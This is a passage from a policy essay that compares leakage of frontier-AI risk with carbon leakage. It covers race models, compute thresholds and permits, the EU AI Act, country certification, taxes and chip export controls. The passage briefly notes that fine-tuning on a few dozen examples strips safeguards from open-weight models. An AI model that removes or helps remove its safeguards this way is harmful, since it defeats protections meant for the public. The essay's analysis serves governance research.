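If B does not respond, the restraint lowers the combined risk by 1.92 percentage points. If B's risk rises to 5%, the combined risk goes back up by 0.98 points, so the leakage rate is 0.98 ÷ 1.92, or about 51%. If B's risk rises to 7%, the combined risk goes back up by 2.94 points. The leakage rate is then about 153%, and the combined risk is higher than it was without the restraint. The restraint and B's response cancel out when B's risk rises to just under 6%.

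The carbon method of dividing B's increase by A's cut works quite well here. It gives 50% and 150%, almost the same answers, because the chance of both developers causing a catastrophe is tiny. The method fails when the risks are larger. If A and B each carried a 50% risk, the combined risk would be 75%. Cutting A's risk to 25% would lower the combined risk only to 62.5%, because B would still cause a catastrophe in half of the cases in which A no longer did.

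Leakage above 100% is also easier to imagine for AI than for steel. If B sees a chance to get ahead, it can add risk by skipping some tests, without taking over any of A's work.

### When the risks are linked

Independence is a strong assumption, since developers copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. Suppose A and B train their models the same way, and any hidden flaw bad enough to defeat A's precautions would also defeat B's if B is no more careful than A. The combined risk is then the larger of the two, so it starts at 4%.

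If developer A cuts its risk from 4% to 2% and developer B stays at 4%, the combined risk is still 4%, the higher of the two. Leakage is zero because B has not changed, yet A's restraint has achieved nothing. If A's cut instead causes B's risk to rise to 5%, the combined risk also rises to 5%. Dividing B's increase by A's cut would give a leakage rate of 50%. For carbon, that would mean half of the benefit remained, but here the restraint has made things worse. A rule that brought both developers down to 2% would halve the original risk.

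The risks are also linked if only the first developer to build a much more powerful system can cause a catastrophe. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be first, and that whichever is first has a 4% chance of causing one. The combined risk is again 4%. If A cuts its risk to 2% without slowing down, the combined risk falls to 3%. If doing so slows A enough that B has a 90% chance of being first, the combined risk falls only to 3.8%.

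B's response matters even more. If B rushes and its risk rises to 5%, the combined risk is 4.7%, which is higher than with no restraint. But B might relax once A is no longer close behind. If B used the time to cut its risk to 3%, the combined risk would be 2.9%.

### Who gets there first

Whether a German mill emits a tonne of carbon before or after a Chinese one hardly affects the climate, and neither mill gains by emitting first. In AI, being first could be very valuable, and economists and AI researchers have modelled how this affects safety.

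*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster, which is 30% if the winner chose 0.7. The model also includes how much teams dislike losing, called enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

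If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, then

Chance of disaster = 1 − range of skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

The chance of disaster is zero if the range of skill is at least as large as the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. A wide range means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. With a range of 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces the chance from 50% to zero. If they instead keep the same enmity but know their own skill, or everyone's, it rises to 67%.

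When every team's skill is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. Armstrong and colleagues did not study a rule that binds only one team, but their model can easily include one. Suppose the enmity is 1 and a law requires only the leader to take complete precautions. The second team can then win by cutting its own safety to just below 1 minus the leader's lead.

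| Leader's lead in skill | Chance of disaster with no rule | Chance of disaster with a rule for the leader only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 80% |

The rule helps when the lead is small. Without it, the leader would have dropped most of its precautions to stay in front, whereas the second team has to drop only a few to overtake a restrained leader. The rule does a lot of harm when the lead is large, because the leader would have been careful anyway and the second team has to be reckless to win. The restrained team loses the race in all three cases, so losing the lead is a poor guide to whether the restraint was a mistake.

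A safety rule that binds only the leading team can be worse than no rule. If the leader has a lead of 0.2 and the law requires it to meet a safety level of 0.3, the second team wins with a level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to about 90%. A law that made both teams take complete precautions would eliminate the risk in every case. The percentages are only illustrative, because real developers can't measure each other's skill this precisely and many precautions barely slow them down.

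Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied two rival states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Slowing the leader can then increase the danger by helping the trailing state catch up. But if the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will cut corners on safety for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

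In their model, partial safety improvements can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a powerful version of a technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and both states consider it too dangerous to use. Researchers then reduce the chance to 10%, and both states deploy it. If the risks are independent, the combined chance of disaster rises from zero to 19%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when states are not yet using the riskiest versions.

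*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance gives a much better chance of winning.

### Why speed matters

Cleaner technology reduces the tonnes of carbon that factories emit, but not the harm each tonne does. The same advance in AI, however, can be less dangerous if it happens later, because safety research can progress in the meantime. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its calibration, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

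Slowing down isn't always safer. Some of the danger comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and some from dangerous models already in use. A slower developer has more time to learn before training each stronger model but spends longer with the models it already has. In Gan's model, if all the danger came from models in use and were the same at every level of capability, slowing down would only add risk.

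In a scenario where three developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule sets the same pace for all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and Gan treats it as the top of a range from 25% to 75%.

His result for a single restrained developer is more useful here than the percentages. When one developer slows to the common pace, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way. Leakage is therefore negative, which would be a very good outcome for a carbon policy. But the restraint still achieves much less than the same rule would if it bound everyone, because the other developers keep racing for the prize.

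### How a rival would respond

The outcome of the two-developer example depends on whether B moves to 3%, 5% or 7%, and theory does not settle which. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe need not deter a developer. If a catastrophe hurts the winner and the losers equally, it cancels out when a developer compares going first with letting someone else go first.

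Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, and safety advances at a fixed speed. The risk depends only on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety, so the firm behind adds no risk until it takes the lead. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the danger is low, the firms race.
- If it is high, they can hold to a safe pace without any government, and a race at full speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.
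- In between, either can happen, depending on what each expects the other to do.

One of their numerical examples falls into the middle range. A firm with a small lead slows to a safe pace until its rival catches up. If both then keep to that pace, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If they resume the race, the leader has given up its lead in exchange for a short period without risk. Its payoff is then 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race if it expects its rival to race.

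The two papers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what a developer can achieve by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the risk to itself, at least for a while. If a rival would take the same risk immediately, holding back protects nobody. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. When firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a firm that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

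A little evidence about how people behave comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

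Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, or when they were falling behind. Those who were ahead tended to be more careful. This suggests that an unrestrained developer might become safer when its rival holds back, because it would see its rival choose safety and would be ahead. But these findings were exploratory, and the data did not support the main hypothesis, that people would take fewer risks when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Also, a setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

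### The missing unit

A regulator can work out most of a steel mill's emissions from the fuel and materials it uses. Every tonne of carbon that burns completely produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whoever burns it, and an inspector can check the coal bills. AI risk has no agreed unit. Experts can guess at the probability of a catastrophe, but they have no record of past catastrophes to check their guesses against, so governments have to measure something else.

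The simplest substitute for a direct measure of AI risk is the number of calculations used to train a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that large-scale AI development is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and that officials can measure and verify the amount of computing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that a regulator can know this number before training starts. It says that more computing tends to produce more capable and riskier models, but acknowledges that this link is controversial.

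The amount of computing a developer uses can understate or overstate risk. As methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same level of danger. Sastry and colleagues also warn about narrow models that need little computing but have dangerous abilities. A developer that does more safety research uses more computing, so it looks riskier if the regulator counts all of it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. It supports using computing thresholds as a first filter, but not as the basis for high-stakes decisions.

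Computing power adds up, unlike the risk it stands for. Ten training runs of equal size use as much computing as one run ten times larger, but the large run may produce a model with abilities that none of the ten smaller ones has. Leakage measured in chips can therefore misstate how much risk has leaked. In the example of the public shareholder, leakage was 60% measured in chips. If the rival created twice as much risk per chip, leakage measured in risk would be 120%, assuming that risk grew in proportion to the number of chips. For steel, an economist could make this correction by looking up the dirtier mill's emissions.

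**Capability tests.** Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers capability an imperfect proxy too. A test shows what a model did under certain conditions, and a low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly. Scores also depend on the test. The same Chinese model lagged further behind on AISI's simulated networks than on its short hacking tasks. A capable model with strong safeguards may also be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download and alter. Nor can test scores be added together, because two models that each solve half of the problems are not as dangerous as one that solves all of them, and may both fail on the same half.

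A safety audit can check whether a developer tests its models, protects them from theft and lets staff report problems, which are differences between developers that computing power and capability tests miss. But an audit measures effort, and nobody yet knows how much protection a given amount of effort provides against loss of control. A developer could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model because the procedures were wrong.

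Audits can also overlook the speed of development. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it does not limit how fast they develop AI, so each still gains just as much from speeding up. In his model, raising the share of computing power that every developer must use for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, but the common rule on pace lowers it much further.

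### Permits for risky computing

Christoph's World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* tries to combine these measures in a single number by proposing a trading system for computing power. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing available for them. Developers would buy permits and could trade them, as companies do with carbon allowances.

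The permits would also be weighted by risk. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier based on its safeguards and the risk that people will misuse its models. For a run that uses 100 units of computing, a developer with good safeguards might need 80 permits, while one with poor safeguards might need 150. This would give developers a financial reason to be careful, which a plain cap on computing would not.

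However, setting the multiplier requires the missing information about how much risk each developer creates per unit of training. Suppose a careful developer has a multiplier of 1 and a careless one has a multiplier of 2. If the careful developer sells 100 permits, it gives up 100 units of training and the careless one can do 50. If the careless developer creates twice as much risk per unit, the trade does not change the total. If it creates four times as much, the trade doubles the risk from those permits. In a carbon market, by contrast, it makes no difference to the climate which plant uses an allowance.

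A cap on total computing also does not limit the size of the largest run. One developer could buy most of the permits and use them for a single training run far larger than anyone else's. A permit system would need a separate limit on the size of each run to prevent this.

Christoph recognises that "compute is not harm", and he would use permits alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He also expects developers to try splitting large runs into smaller ones to stay below the threshold. He replies that banking regulators face similar problems when they decide how much capital a bank must hold against risky loans, and that an imperfect price is better than none.

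The argument for a rough price is persuasive for harms that grow with total use, because even a rough price reduces the total. It is weaker for loss of control, because a price can make most developers safer without restraining the most reckless one, if it is outside the pricing system or rich enough to pay.

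## What conditions on market access could reach in AI

Governments can't yet measure AI risk well enough to put a price on it, but they can decide which AI models companies may sell to their citizens. The EU already does this, and its rules also bind foreign developers. Researchers have proposed going further, for example by restricting trade with whole countries or taxing AI use. Such measures can influence developers that want foreign customers, but they have much less effect on developers that don't and on models that developers never sell.

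### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the existing law closest to a border measure for AI. Article 2 applies the Act to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Some of the Act's rules also cover a foreign company that supplies its AI system only outside the EU, if someone in the EU uses the output.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers' duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft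 and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that a developer can rebut this presumption. The presumption works a little like the CBAM's default values, because the regulator assumes the worse case from a rough figure and the company has to prove otherwise.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, test a model and require the developer to fix a problem. It can also restrict sales of the model or have the developer withdraw it. Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large company can face a large fine even if it sells little in Europe. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before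 August 2025 into compliance.

The copyright duty also concerns what a developer did abroad. EU law lets authors and publishers forbid companies to copy their work for text and data mining, which includes much AI training. According to *Recital 106* of the Act's preamble, anyone who sells a model in the EU should respect these opt-outs wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe by training in a country with lower copyright standards. The CBAM charges for emissions from a foreign mill for a similar reason.

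It is unclear how far this duty extends. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) identifies recital 106 as the main point of dispute. Copyright law normally applies only to copying within a country's territory, and a recital explains a law without creating duties. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* adds that the recital explicitly refers to the copyright policy but not to the published summary of training material.

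The checks are also weaker than those for steel. Under the CBAM, an accredited verifier has to confirm a plant's emissions figures before an importer can use them. Under the corresponding text for AI training, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the Commission's AI Office should monitor whether a developer has a copyright policy and has published its summary of the training data, but should not check that data work by work. A developer could therefore adopt a good policy and break it, and copyright owners would have to discover this and sue.

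The AI Act sets a standard rather than a price like the CBAM's, so a developer can't buy permission to sell a model that breaks the Act. A rich company might treat the fines as a cost of doing business, which is why the power to take a model off the market matters. A standard also means the Commission doesn't have to put a price on AI risk. The disadvantage is that a developer gains nothing under the Act by being safer than the standard requires, whereas a steel mill lowers the CBAM charge on its steel with every tonne of emissions it cuts.

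### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a stronger condition that applies to countries. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum safety standards and certify the countries that enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods if anyone in the supply chain had used AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export AI chips and models to uncertified countries.

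Civil aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each government oversees its airlines. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. An airline with an excellent safety record could therefore lose its American routes because its government's inspectors are not good enough.

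In one version of the AI standards, each country would require licences for three things:

- training and releasing a model that takes more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ calculations
- running a company that trains such models
- operating a data centre with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips

Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers. This rule would apply before a model is on sale anywhere, so it would cover development work that a condition on sales misses. A small country that lacks the experts to monitor its companies could ask the organisation to do so, while keeping the power to punish them.

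Trager and colleagues also address the problem that punishing another country is costly, so each government would rather leave it to others. The stronger version of their plan requires a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Enforcement then happens by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. But such an agreement needs more political will to start, and it could unravel if a few large markets left.

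The import ban would be very hard to apply to ordinary goods. The Montreal Protocol's members never adopted a similar ban on products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and using AI leaves even less of a trace in the finished product. A supplier of car parts might have used an uncertified model to design a bracket or write a few lines of software, and the car would look the same. Trager and colleagues mention ways to track the origin of digital products but acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on uncertified AI services would be more practical.

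Certification may also offer too little in return. Trager and colleagues expect that a country would need certification to buy advanced chips, but that certification alone would not be enough, because export controls also depend on other considerations. If China still couldn't buy the best American chips after adopting strict safety rules, it would have much less reason to adopt them.

### Allowances and taxes

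Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, use the term "AI leakage" for companies relocating to avoid paying for the right to compute. Their proposed trading system would limit the electrical power that companies use to run AI models for customers. To keep companies from leaving, it would give them free allowances, as the EU does for steelmakers:

Allowances = amount of computing × benchmark power per calculation × assistance factor

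The regulator could raise the assistance factor for companies that seem likely to leave. Suppose a company does 100 units of computing, the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computing, and the assistance factor is 1. The company then gets 100 allowances. If it is efficient enough to need only 80, it can sell the other 20.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would compute less under their system, but the proof treats the company's free allowances as fixed, whereas the system's formula raises them as the company computes more. A company that doubles its computing to 200 units eventually gets 200 allowances, uses 160 and sells 40. It still has a reason to use less power for each calculation but little reason to do fewer calculations, which is the usual drawback of allocating allowances by output.

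The system is meant to save energy and help small companies compete, and it would do little for safety. It leaves out training, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all computing would harm research. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model without using any allowances. If the model then needed little power to run, the developer could profit by selling its spare allowances.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, compare several things a government could tax, and how companies might respond:

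| What the government taxes | Does the tax reach training? | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' use of AI services | Mostly not | Develop its own model |
| Computing rented from data centres | Yes | Build its own data centre |
| Electricity and water used by data centres | Yes | Move the computing elsewhere |

A tax on use comes closest to a border adjustment. A German customer pays the same tax whether the model runs in Frankfurt or Texas, so moving the data centre doesn't lower the tax. A tax on German data centres would give companies a reason to serve the same customer from abroad. But a tax on use mostly doesn't cover training, and a developer that uses a dangerous model only for its own research pays nothing.

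A flat tax also treats careful and careless developers alike. Faivre and Cen suggest lower rates for systems that do well on safety tests, but warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without making their systems much safer. They also worry that a company that pays the tax may feel entitled to continue as before, which is especially dangerous if the harm can't be undone. Taxes may be more useful for funding the experts who test models and enforce the other rules.

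### Whether developers follow one rule everywhere

A condition on sales has a much larger effect if developers apply it to everything they make. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) assessed the first draft of the AI Act against Bradford's conditions for this. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread abroad, both through companies' choices and through other governments' laws.

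Most of the conditions looked favourable. The EU is a large market, and multinational companies supply much of its AI. The EU's rules were likely to be stricter than those of other large markets, and it had the expertise to enforce them. Demand for some AI products seemed unlikely to fall much if compliance made them more expensive or less useful.

The cost of splitting products was less certain. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to be high when a rule affects an early stage of development, since a company would have to build and maintain two separate systems. They thought companies would probably follow the EU's rules elsewhere for products such as medical devices, but that this was less likely for credit scoring, where products already differ between regions. They also thought developers of general-purpose models might follow EU rules everywhere, because they would want products built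 on their models to comply.

For the most capable models, the cost of offering a different version in one market depends heavily on what the rule covers. A developer that wanted to respect copyright opt-outs only for European customers would have to train two models, which is very expensive. Following a rule about what a model may answer in only one market is much cheaper, because the developer can add filters, instructions or a little extra training for those customers.

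Companies already offer less restricted models to some types of customer. In June 2025, Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for American national security agencies. These versions refuse less often when they handle classified material. Microsoft lets approved business customers weaken the filters on the OpenAI models it hosts. A developer could use the same methods to separate customers by region, giving Europeans a more restricted model than everyone else.

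Other companies have kept products out of the EU, at least for a while. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't offer it in the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns. Apple delayed its main AI features in the EU in 2024, citing competition rules, and brought them to European iPhones the following spring. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release new image-processing Llama models in the EU, because it considered European regulation unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 3.2 then denied European companies the right to use those models directly.

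These disputes show that large companies are willing to give up European sales for months. But the disputes were about privacy, competition and data, so we can't infer from them how a developer would respond to a costly rule about catastrophic risk.

Most developers also seem to want to stay in the EU market. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps developers show that they comply with the Act, while Meta refused. The code's effect on their behaviour is hard to judge because several signatories already had similar safety policies.

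### Keeping the riskier model elsewhere

If a developer sells a well-guarded model in Europe and a looser version elsewhere, the result resembles resource shuffling, because European customers get the safer product while the riskier one stays in use. A steelmaker can do this only until it runs out of clean steel, but an AI developer has no such limit, because copying a model costs almost nothing and one guarded version can serve every European customer.

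The AI case is better in one respect, because the developer has to do some safety work to produce the guarded version, whereas a steelmaker can shuffle its output between markets without changing how it makes any of it. The developer can then offer the guarded version everywhere at little extra cost, and probably will if customers don't notice the difference, as with better protection against theft. But if customers elsewhere dislike refusals and would switch to a rival, the developer has a reason to keep both versions.

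How much this matters depends on the harm. A safer European version protects Europeans from bad medical advice, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using the looser version from another country against European hospitals.

The EU could adopt a rule against shuffling, as it plans to for steel. Access to the European market would depend on how a developer handles all its models of similar ability, including those it doesn't sell there. This would prevent the split, but the EU would be claiming far more control over foreign activity than it does under the AI Act. Compliance would also become more expensive, so more developers might leave.

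### What a condition on sales does not reach

**Models used only internally.** Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market. A developer could use a new model to write code or run experiments for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. During that time, someone could steal the model or the developer could lose control of it.

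The CBAM also counts the emissions embedded in the materials a plant buys, which suggests a partial remedy. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to account for the internal models it used to build the one it sells. The rule would still not cover a developer that keeps all its best models to itself.

**Downloadable weights.** People can copy and run an open-weight model without buying anything from the developer. Gomes doubts that one country's restrictions can contain such models. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free programs let people run the smaller ones on ordinary computers. The EU can fine a company that publishes a dangerous model and also does business in Europe, but it has much less leverage over an anonymous group.

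Publishing a model with safeguards is not enough either. AISI found that users can remove them in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Under EU guidelines, a person who changes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant.

Strict rules could also push people towards these models. Gomes warns that users may move from monitored cloud services to their own computers or to less supervised foreign companies. Part of the evidence is a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that their employees used banned AI tools. The survey shows that employees get around bans, but not that bans increase total use or total risk.

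The EU AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that similar exemptions recur across the countries it studied. Governments often keep their military AI rules secret, so outsiders can't tell whether such rules exist. Trager and colleagues also leave military AI out of their plan because they expect progress on it to be slower.

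Foreign customers also matter less to a developer with a large market at home. According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Developers in both countries can sell to hundreds of millions of people without exporting. A Chinese company that earns nearly all its money in China is in much the same position as an Indian mill that sells nearly all its steel in India.

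**Harm can cross borders without a sale.** Trager and colleagues note that someone could use AI to design a pathogen in one country and release it in another, or to send fraudulent messages to people anywhere. A country that bars the model from its market is still exposed to these harms. Barring carbon-intensive goods doesn't keep out the harm from their emissions either, but in AI a single developer outside the rules could cause most of the harm.

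### The chip supply

Governments can deny AI developers the most advanced chips because only a few companies make them, and those companies depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers this ability to deny access one reason computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Climate policy lacks this leverage, since steelmakers, for example, can buy furnaces, coal and ore from many countries. Chip controls take effect before training starts, so they can reach internal and military models, and developers with no foreign customers.

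The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, with mixed results. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, far fewer than a frontier developer uses.

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to find ways to use fewer chips. Bornstein and Bedi argue that this pressure helped produce DeepSeek's efficient methods. Unlike cleaner technology, which lowers emissions as it spreads, more efficient training puts dangerous capabilities within reach of more developers.

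Chip controls also don't depend on how carefully a developer works. To make access to chips depend on safety, governments would have to know what buyers do with them. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of chips. Cloud companies already keep useful billing records, and software can distinguish AI training from other kinds of work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested that software on customers who try to disguise their work.

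A more ambitious idea is to build a secure meter into every chip. According to estimates Ansari cites, the meter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If companies started now, the meters would be common between 2032 and 2034. Chip production may be less concentrated by then, so a country that refused the metered chips could buy others. Ansari argues that the meters don't have to be unbreakable, as long as inspectors can tell if someone has tampered with them.

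Other countries have good reasons to distrust this kind of power. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. The rest already depend on foreign companies, and conditions on chips would deepen that dependence. The countries that control the supply could also use it to protect their own industries in the name of safety. They would have to restrict their own developers by law, since export controls do not apply to chips bought at home.

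For now, chip controls are better at limiting how many developers reach the frontier than at making those developers careful, but having fewer developers at the frontier still lowers the risk of an accident.

### Developers in the same country

A government can set conditions for developers at home without a border measure, by passing a law that covers every company selling AI in the country. If it can't get such a law passed, it can still decide what public bodies buy. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. The order isn't about catastrophic risk, but it shows that a government can attach conditions to a model's behaviour without new legislation, though the next president could replace those conditions just as easily.

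The size of public contracts limits this leverage. The American defence department's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, while the leading developers earn billions of dollars a year. If a $200 million contract required safety tests that cost $20 million, a developer would probably agree. If it required a pause that cost $2 billion in lost sales, the developer would give up the contract. But developers may value public customers for more than the money. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1.

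A developer can also build a special version of its model for the government and change nothing else. To prevent this, the conditions would have to cover the whole company, including how it tests and protects its internal models. In the earlier example, a government used its shares in developer A to cancel a dangerous training run, and developer B rented most of the chips. The government could refuse to buy from B unless B accepted the same limit. If B refused, it would lose public customers but could still sell to private ones.

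Public buyers do not always want more safety. An army may prefer a model with fewer restrictions, and buying it would reward the less restrained developer.

Governments could also attach safety conditions to the tax breaks they give data centres. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or add conditions to such incentives because of their social impact. Safety conditions would cover training as well as sales, but a company could avoid a state's conditions by building elsewhere, so they would work best as national policy.

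### American opposition

The United States objects strongly to foreign rules for its AI companies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance criticised governments that were considering tighter rules for American technology companies and said America would not accept them. Later that month, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines. In August he threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The United States has more control over chips than any other country, and may therefore use that control to weaken other countries' AI rules. In December 2025, the American trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

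The EU's rules fall mainly on American companies, as some Americans complain, because those companies make most of the leading models. But the rules also apply to European developers such as Mistral, and the EU gives critics of the CBAM much the same answer. A stronger objection is that foreign customers have no vote on EU rules, though this hardly applies if developers make a separate European version of their models.

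American opposition also makes the EU's threats less credible. If the Commission took several leading American models off the market at once, European companies that rely on them would suffer, and the United States would probably retaliate. Threats of fines and orders to fix particular problems are more credible. A threat to exclude one developer is also more credible if its rivals comply, because European customers could switch to those rivals.
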